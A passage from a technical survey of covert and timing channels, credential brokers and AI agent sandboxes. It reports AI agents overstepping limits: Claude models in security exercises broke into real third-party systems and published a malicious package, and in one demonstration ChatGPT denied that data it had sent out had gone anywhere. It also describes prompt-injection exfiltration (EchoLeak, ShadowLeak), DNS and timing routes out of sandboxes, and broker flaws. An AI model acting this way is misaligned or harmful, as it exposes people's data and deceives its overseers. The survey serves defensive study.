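A separate cache for each user closes that gap too, but loses the savings from text that users have in common. *Mirage* (2026) tries to keep them with a shared cache, disguising response times only when requests start to look like probing. Sun and Xiao prove a limit on any such compromise. Customers can observe a faster response, so if their observations must be the same whether or not a text is in the cache, the response cannot be faster. More generally, if the provider allows an advantage of at most ε,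 a customer's benefit from text written by k other accounts is at most of the order of kε. At ε = 0 only the provider gains, because it does less computing while its customers wait as long as before.

### Random delays and fuzzy clocks

The simplest response to a timing channel is to add noise. Suppose the payroll system takes 5 milliseconds longer when an employee has a leave record, and the company adds a random delay with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. A single reply then reveals very little, but averaging n replies divides the error by √n. With 1,600 replies about this employee and 1,600 about someone known to have no record, the uncertainty in the difference is only 1.8 milliseconds, so the agent can clearly detect the 5-millisecond gap. If the noise is ten times larger, the agent needs 100 times as many replies.

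In Sun and Xiao's measurements, noise had to delay each response by an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to reduce the observer's advantage to 0.1 on an idle server. That delay was 9 to 16 times the time saved by the cache.

Hu (1991), in *Reducing Timing Channels with Fuzzy Time*, added the noise to the clocks instead. The technique, developed for a secure operating system at Digital Equipment Corporation, makes every clock available to a program slightly and randomly wrong, including the signals that tell it when a disk has finished. The program can then measure a short delay only by repeating it many times. Hu reported good results against some of the fastest known channels, with little loss of performance. But the method assumes that the program has no better clock, and as Lipner observed of virtual clocks, people outside the system have their own sense of time. An agent with a network connection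 can get the time from another computer, and someone watching its traffic doesn't rely on the sandbox's clock.

Another design from the same period deals with the payroll database, whose secret part could signal by delaying its acknowledgements. Blocking the acknowledgements made the database unreliable, so Moskowitz, Kang and their colleagues at the Naval Research Laboratory developed a device called the pump. It stores each message for the secret part and sends the acknowledgement in that part's place, after a random delay. The average delay follows a moving average of the secret part's recent response times. The acknowledgement confirms that the message is stored, and longer delays slow the sender when the secret part falls behind, so the pump's store doesn't overflow.

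If the moving average covers the last m responses, delaying one by d seconds changes the average by only d/m seconds. With m = 100, a one-second delay changes it by 10 milliseconds, which the randomness can hide. The secret part can still send a signal by responding slowly for a long time. The pump makes the channel slower and noisier without giving up reliability, but it does not close it.

### A bound on leakage over time

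With random delays, leakage can keep growing in proportion to time. *Predictive Black-Box Mitigation of Timing Channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) presents a mitigator that makes it grow far more slowly. The mitigator holds each reply until the next slot in a preset schedule. As long as a reply is ready for every slot, the observer learns nothing from the timing. If no reply is ready, the observer sees an empty slot, and the mitigator switches to a slower schedule.

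In a simple version, the slots are q seconds apart at first, and the gap doubles after every miss. By the time of the Nth miss, at least

q (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᴺ⁻¹) = q (2ᴺ − 1)

seconds have passed. A system that has run for T seconds can therefore have had at most log₂(T/q + 1) misses. The times of the misses determine everything that an observer can learn from the schedule. Each possible miss either fell in one of at most T/q slots or has not happened, so

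leakage ≤ [log₂(T/q + 1)]² bits.

The table compares this limit, for slots that start one second apart, with an open channel of one bit per second.

| Running time | Limit with the mitigator | Open channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 140 bits | 3,600 bits |
| 1 day | 269 bits | 86,400 bits |
| 1 year | 621 bits | 31.5 million bits |

After a year, a table of 1,000 salaries at 10 bits each would be mostly safe, but the first miss could reveal a diagnosis. The scheme also adds delay, since after ten misses the slots are 1,024 times as far apart as at the start. In this version, a quiet period with no requests also counts as a miss. A 2011 paper by the same researchers lets the schedule depend on public information, such as when a request arrived. Under reasonable assumptions, the limit then grows with the logarithm of the running time instead of the square of that logarithm.

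### Fixed delays and constant-rate sending

A timing channel is completely closed only if the schedule doesn't depend on the secret. The payroll system would have to answer every query after the same delay, as long as its slowest query takes. If an average query takes 20 milliseconds and the slowest takes 2 seconds, every answer would take 100 times the previous average. Equal delays are still not enough if a slow query holds up other people's requests, as with Sun and Xiao's cache. Sun and Xiao describe a design that would hide a single server's cache exactly, but it would have to lengthen every processing step that might have used the cache, so the total added delay would grow with running time even if the cache were rarely used.

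The equivalent for the agent's own traffic is to send packets of one size at a constant rate, filling the gaps with dummy packets. Sending a 1,000-byte packet every 50 milliseconds uses 1.7 gigabytes a day in each direction, even if the agent does nothing, and delays a message by 25 milliseconds on average. This is affordable for one agent on an office network but expensive for a provider with millions of users.

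Sending at a constant rate only while the agent is working uses less traffic than sending all the time, but it reveals how long the work took. A response of up to 1,024 packets has 1,024 possible lengths, so its length can carry up to 10 bits. Padding each response to the next power of two leaves 11 possible lengths, which can carry at most 3.5 bits, and less than doubles the traffic.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor for an agent's outgoing messages. Metere measures how much each covert channel still leaks as the mutual information between the bits a test sender hid and the bits a receiver recovered. Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Dummy packets can hide that choice from someone watching the network, but not from the recipient.

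### seL4 and time protection

If a sandbox and a credential broker run on the same processor, they can also affect each other's speed through the hardware they share. The best-known proof about such a system concerns seL4, a microkernel (an operating system reduced to a small core). *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (2013) proves a version of noninterference for the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. As in Rushby's work on encryption devices, this property means that information can flow between parts of the system only along permitted routes. The proof assumes that the compiler, hardware, start-up code and assembly code are correct.

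The proof covers storage channels and what the paper calls logical time, but not fine-grained hardware timing. It relies on a scheduler that gives each part of the system fixed turns on the processor, whether or not it has work to do. A program therefore cannot signal by taking a longer turn. But the program can still leave traces in the processor's caches, the small memories that hold recently used data, and so change how fast the next program runs.

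In *The last mile*, Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014) concluded that formal analysis could not yet deal with timing channels, so they measured them instead. They collected 2,000 hours of observations of two channels on seL4, one through a processor cache and the other through the network response time of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) argued that operating systems should prevent timing leaks just as they already stop programs from reading each other's memory, and built a version of seL4 that tries to do so. When the processor switches from one part of the system to another, the kernel clears the hardware state that could affect timing. Clearing takes longer when the last program left more of this state behind, so the kernel also pads the switch to a fixed length. Caches shared by several processor cores need to be divided instead. Ge tested the design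 on Arm and x86 processors.

*Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) points out that the original seL4 verification does not model time, so it cannot support any claim about timing channels. The paper argues that a proof is possible if the hardware meets a contract with the operating system that lets the kernel divide or reset everything that affects timing. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) works towards such a proof by building on the existing information-flow proof.

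In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) modified the OpenC910, a processor that runs instructions out of order to save time, so that it can clear this state with help from software. They report that the change fully protects against timing channels in the core and reduces performance by 1.0%. This is far below the penalty that Lipner expected in the 1970s, but it applies to a core modified for the purpose. A kernel cannot clear hardware state if the chip provides no way to do so.

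Time protection also deals only with delays caused by shared hardware. A payroll program that needs more steps to process a larger salary would still take longer on seL4, and the agent could detect the difference from when the reply arrives.

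## Deployed sandboxes: what their makers document and what has gone wrong

The makers of commercial sandboxes promise much less than the seL4 proofs establish. GitHub's *Security Architecture* excludes side channels and covert channels from the threat model for its agent product. These companies do promise that the agent can use services without having access to the real keys for them.

### One request through a credential broker

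Varlock is a tool that developers run on their own computers, and its documentation uses a payment key as the example. In Varlock's *Credential proxy*, a request goes through these steps:

1. The developer marks the key as secret and names the host that may receive it, in this case the payment service. Varlock starts the agent with a placeholder where the key would be. The placeholder can have the same form as a real key, because the payment service's software library may reject a string that doesn't.
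2. The agent writes a request that contains the placeholder. Settings that the agent inherits at the start send the request through the broker.
3. The broker checks that the request is going to the named host and that the host's security certificate is genuine. Only then does it replace the placeholder with the key.
4. The payment service carries out the request and replies.
5. The broker searches the reply for the key, puts the placeholder back wherever it finds it, logs the request and passes the reply to the agent.

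Step 5 is the weakest. Varlock guarantees that the key goes only to the named host, but it cannot stop that host from sending the key back, and its documentation acknowledges that its filtering of replies is incomplete. Docker's *Manage credentials* warns that a similar filter "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden". Varlock's documentation says that real services rarely return credentials, and advises developers to name only hosts they trust not to. That trust is reasonable for an established payment service.

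The reply also contains the data the agent asked for. The broker checks the reply for the key but not for customers' names or payment amounts, so those reach the agent's context in full. If the key permits refunds, the agent can issue them. Varlock's rules can match the type of request as well as the host, so a developer could let the agent look up payments but not make them.

Varlock also warns that the broker is not a sandbox. By default, the agent can still connect to any other host, but without the key. An agent that has read the payroll table could therefore send it anywhere, unless the developer turns on the stricter network mode and adds a sandbox.

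### GitHub, Anthropic and Docker

Three larger products combine a broker with a sandbox. GitHub's *Under the hood* introduced the security design of GitHub Agentic Workflows in March 2026. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that runs agents in Anthropic's cloud. Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents on the developer's own computer, inside virtual machines, which behave like separate computers.

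| Product | What it keeps from the agent | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Model keys, tool credentials and permission to write | Read the repository, reach listed sites and propose a limited number of changes |
| Anthropic Managed Agents | Repository tokens and tool credentials | Push code and use every tool connected to the session |
| Docker Sandboxes | Service keys and private signing keys | Use approved services and request signatures |

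Of the three designs, only GitHub's is built around holding back what the agent writes. On GitHub's ordinary automation service, all steps of a job share the same environment, so an agent there could read keys from settings and configuration files. Agentic Workflows puts the agent in its own container behind a firewall. One trusted container holds the tool credentials, and another holds the language model key.

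The agent can read the repository, but its changes wait in a buffer until it has finished. Software then checks that each change is of a permitted type, enforces limits such as three pull requests (proposed code changes) per run, and removes unwanted content such as links and keys. A second AI model looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. After all these checks, a separate job with write permission publishes what is left.

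GitHub built this because agents "can still do harm even if they do not have access to secrets". Its example is an agent that floods a project with pointless issues and pull requests until the maintainers can't cope. Limiting the number of changes works well against that harm but does little to limit information, because three pull requests can hold whole files of text. Restricting the type of change protects a secret much better. If the agent could only attach one label from a list of eight, each run would have nine possible outcomes, counting no label at all, so the labels could carry at most 3.2 bits per run.

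GitHub also warns that the proxy for the language model does not block code already running in the agent's container. That code can't read the key, but it may be able to use the model through the proxy as the agent does.

In Anthropic's first design, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials. To steal them, an attacker only had to plant an instruction that got Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could start new sessions without restrictions. Anthropic considered narrowing the tokens' permissions, but decided that this relied on an assumption about what Claude couldn't do with a limited token, and that the assumption might fail as models improved. It moved the credentials out of the sandbox instead.

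For most tools, a proxy now identifies the agent's session, fetches the right credential from a vault and makes the call. For code repositories, the service uses the access token while setting up the sandbox, and the agent can then push and pull code without handling the token. Anthropic aims to prevent generated code from ever reaching a token, but it doesn't explain how the repository connection keeps authenticating after setup.

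Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to rely on narrow permissions alone, but they are still worth having alongside a vault. The vault stops an attacker from stealing the token, but a hijacked agent can still act through the proxy. Narrow permissions limit the damage it can do there, for example to the one repository it is allowed to push to.

Programmers sign their code to prove who wrote it. With Docker's sandbox, the private key that makes the signatures stays on the developer's computer, and programs in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot read or copy the key. A hijacked agent therefore can't sign anything after the developer closes the sandbox, but the signatures it has already obtained look exactly like the developer's own.

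In Docker's product, configuration also determines whether the agent sees a secret. The developer can install a kit, which is a packaged set of instructions and settings for an agent. If the kit opts out of masking login tokens, the real token enters the sandbox.

### The confused deputy

Lending out authority this way can create what Norm Hardy in 1988 called a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone induces to misuse its authority. In Hardy's example, a compiler had permission to write to the file that held a computer's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file, and the compiler overwrote the records.

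Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* applies the idea to agents that hold credentials for email, databases and cloud services. Anyone who can get such an agent to read their text may be able to direct how it uses all those credentials. A broker holds the credentials instead of the agent, but it is also a deputy because it uses its own authority to act on the agent's requests. This is the third route, in which a trusted component that holds the secret discloses it directly.

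Hartman proposes splitting the broker into two parts. One decides whether to grant a request but holds no credentials, and the other issues credentials only after receiving a signed approval from the first. The agent gets a token that works for a single service and expires within seconds or minutes, and a person must approve riskier requests. In Hartman's example, an agent that monitors servers would hold one read-only token at a time, valid for 60 seconds, instead of four lasting credentials.

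This greatly reduces what a thief can steal. It does less against an attacker who stays in control of the agent, because the agent can request another token when the first expires, and the broker will issue one if the request looks like ordinary work. A request to send the monthly payroll report would look ordinary, for example, so the broker also has to check the address it is being sent to.

Docker's broker had a fault of this kind, according to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026). When a developer approves a kit's request for a key, Docker records which hosts may receive it. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the broker never used this record. It checked only that the developer had approved the service, then sent the real key to any host listed in the current version of the kit.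 The maker of an approved kit could therefore issue an update that sent the developer's Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to another server without the developer having to approve the change.

The fault appeared in version 0.43.0, released on September 15, 2026, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on November 30. Kennedy demonstrated it with a dummy key and a test server, and nobody has reported a real attack. Docker's keys are available to every sandbox on the machine by default, so a stolen key would usually have been the developer's main one.

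As promised, the product kept raw keys out of the sandbox, but the key could still leak. In terms of robust declassification, an attacker could control where the broker released a secret. The remedy is to check the destination of every request against those the developer approved.

A broker also collects many keys in one place. Hartman describes the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, a gateway that companies use to send requests to many AI services, so it holds keys for all of them. The attackers took cloud credentials, model keys and database passwords, affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. Keeping keys from an agent does not protect them if an attacker takes over the component that holds them.

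### Documents that left through an assistant

In most of the other public cases, the data at risk was the material the agent was working on. EchoLeak, the best known, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails and documents. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that an outsider could extract data by sending a single crafted email. The attack got past a classifier meant to detect planted instructions and a safeguard that removed suspicious links, and the recipient did not have to click anything.

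Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that anything in Copilot's context was at risk. The security company Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed a fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

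Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes EchoLeak to a combination he had already seen in a dozen products: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. Hiding passwords from Copilot would have made no difference, because the attacker wanted the documents, which Copilot has to read to answer questions about them. A labelled-variable design such as FIDES suits this problem better, since it can refuse to send confidential text to an outsider even after the model has read it.

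ShadowLeak was a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. A malicious email could make the agent pass on private data from the user's connected Gmail account. The attacker didn't need the Gmail password because the agent already had permission to read the mail. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company would not have seen the leak on its network. The security company Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI confirmed on September 3 that it had resolved it, according to Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click*.

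### Paths out of code sandboxes

Two disclosures in March 2026 concerned sandboxes that blocked ordinary internet connections but still let programs look up the addresses of websites by name. Each lookup is a message that other computers pass along until it reaches one that can answer, and an outsider may control that computer.

BeyondTrust (2026) found this path in AgentCore Code Interpreter, an Amazon service that runs code for agents. Amazon had advertised the service's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but left name lookups open because the sandbox needed them to reach Amazon's storage service. BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. Amazon introduced a fix in November, withdrew it within weeks, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust published its findings on March 16, 2026, and Amazon closed the path on April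 15.

In BeyondTrust's demonstration, invented customer records, revenue figures and keys left the sandbox. An attacker could take only what the sandbox had permission to read, but the permissions in Amazon's starter kit covered every file in the account's storage and every entry in its secrets manager. Withholding secrets would have helped a great deal, because a sandbox that can read only one file can leak only that file, though that file would still be exposed.

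Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes the same kind of path in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. A user's messages, the text of uploaded files and ChatGPT's conclusions could leave through it. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished fixing it on February 20, 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously.

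Check Point Research tested the flaw with a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms. ChatGPT gave its assessment and also sent it, with the patient's name, to the researchers' server. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT replied that it had not. No broker could have prevented this, because the user had uploaded the results for ChatGPT to read. The attacker needed only a name and a conclusion, which fit in a very short message. This supports Schroeder de Witt's point that a small leak can do great harm when the sender chooses what to send.

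Six months later, Check Point Research disclosed a path between different customers' sandboxes in *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, dated September 8, 2026. The sandboxes had no direct internet access and could not contact each other, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that a sandbox could attach notes to items in this service, and that other accounts' sandboxes could read those notes. The notes were therefore a storage channel in Kemmerer's sense.

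In the demonstration, ChatGPT read email from one account's connected Gmail and delivered it to a session on another account. OpenAI has since shut down the service. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, what an attacker could get depended on what the victim's session could already access. Not connecting Gmail would have protected a user's mail, but hiding the Gmail password from ChatGPT would not have.

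In October, researchers at the security company AIR showed that a flaw in Vercel Sandbox's network filter could let an agent send data beyond its approved destinations (Smalley, 2026, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*). In November, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) covered a flaw, since fixed, in how ChatGPT previewed web content. The flaw could let chats out despite a mode meant to restrict such transfers. Keeping keys in a broker would have protected the keys in both cases, but not the chats or files the agent was using.

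In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot during training through a misconfigured name-lookup service. OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models, then had other agents test its sandboxes. Among other weaknesses, they found that two agents in separate virtual machines could exchange made-up secrets through the timing of shared hardware, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026). OpenAI had instructed the agents to communicate, so the test shows that the channel exists but not that agents would use it unprompted. GitHub's threat model leaves out this kind of channel. OpenAI strengthened its controls and resumed training on October 1, without live internet access.

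### Anthropic's test environments

In the cases that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, agents with no real secrets to leak obtained other people's secrets during security exercises. In these exercises, a model has to break into a machine belonging to an invented company and find a hidden string. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration.

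Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in environments built by its partner Irregular. Anthropic added a fourth in a fuller account published on September 9.

| Model | What it reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Third-party systems, in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task |
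| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems, which ran a malicious software package it had published, and a security company's database |
| Internal research model | One company's online application; it stopped when it realised the target was real |

Hiding secrets would not have prevented any of this. The test environments had no access to Anthropic's customer data or sensitive internal systems, and the credentials the models used belonged to the organisations they broke into. Anthropic concluded in July that advanced agents without access to sensitive information still "present a substantial threat on their own". It believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the network as intended.

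Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. By default, its security tests now run without internet access. The only outside connection is to the model, its keys stay outside the environment, and staff or partners must verify this setup before each test. Live monitoring can block an action before it runs. Instructions must also explicitly forbid actions such as using the internet, instead of telling the model that it has no access.

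Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. A correct instruction about the network would probably have helped, but Anthropic's later experiments with Mythos 5 give little reason to rely on instructions alone. The model kept taking harmful actions when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

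### Gaps in the public record

These cases can't show how often agents leak secrets. Most are demonstrations by researchers, which establish that a leak was possible in one product until a certain date. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many agents ran and how many leaked secrets.

Anthropic's July review comes closest, with six runs among the 141,006 it examined, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic selected the 141,006 because they might have had internet access, and it is unclear how many did. The models were also running without their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something, so we can infer almost nothing about a payroll agent from this rate.

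The review also missed an incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This turned up no other cases as serious as the four. This is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but such a search would not find a diagnosis that an agent leaked through its choice between two permitted pages.

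Public databases don't give reliable totals either. A count of CVE identifiers, the standard reference numbers for software flaws, would miss the flaw in Amazon's sandbox because it has none (The Hacker News, 2026). The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists the flaw but overstates it. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (OECD, 2026) classes it as "a realized security breach", although BeyondTrust had demonstrated it with invented records.

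A company's statement that it knows of no attacks is also weak evidence that none happened, because these leaks can be very hard to notice. Docker's log showed the redirected connection as allowed but did not show that a key had been sent with it. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had detected the break-in.

Nearly all the published cases involve readable text or keys leaving a system, which is the easiest kind of leak to demonstrate. None involves an agent working out a salary from permitted totals, or an observer inferring a company's plans from the timing of its agent's traffic, though experiments have shown that similar inferences are possible. Such leaks may be rare, or they may go unnoticed. OpenAI found the timing channel between its sandboxes because it told agents to look for one.
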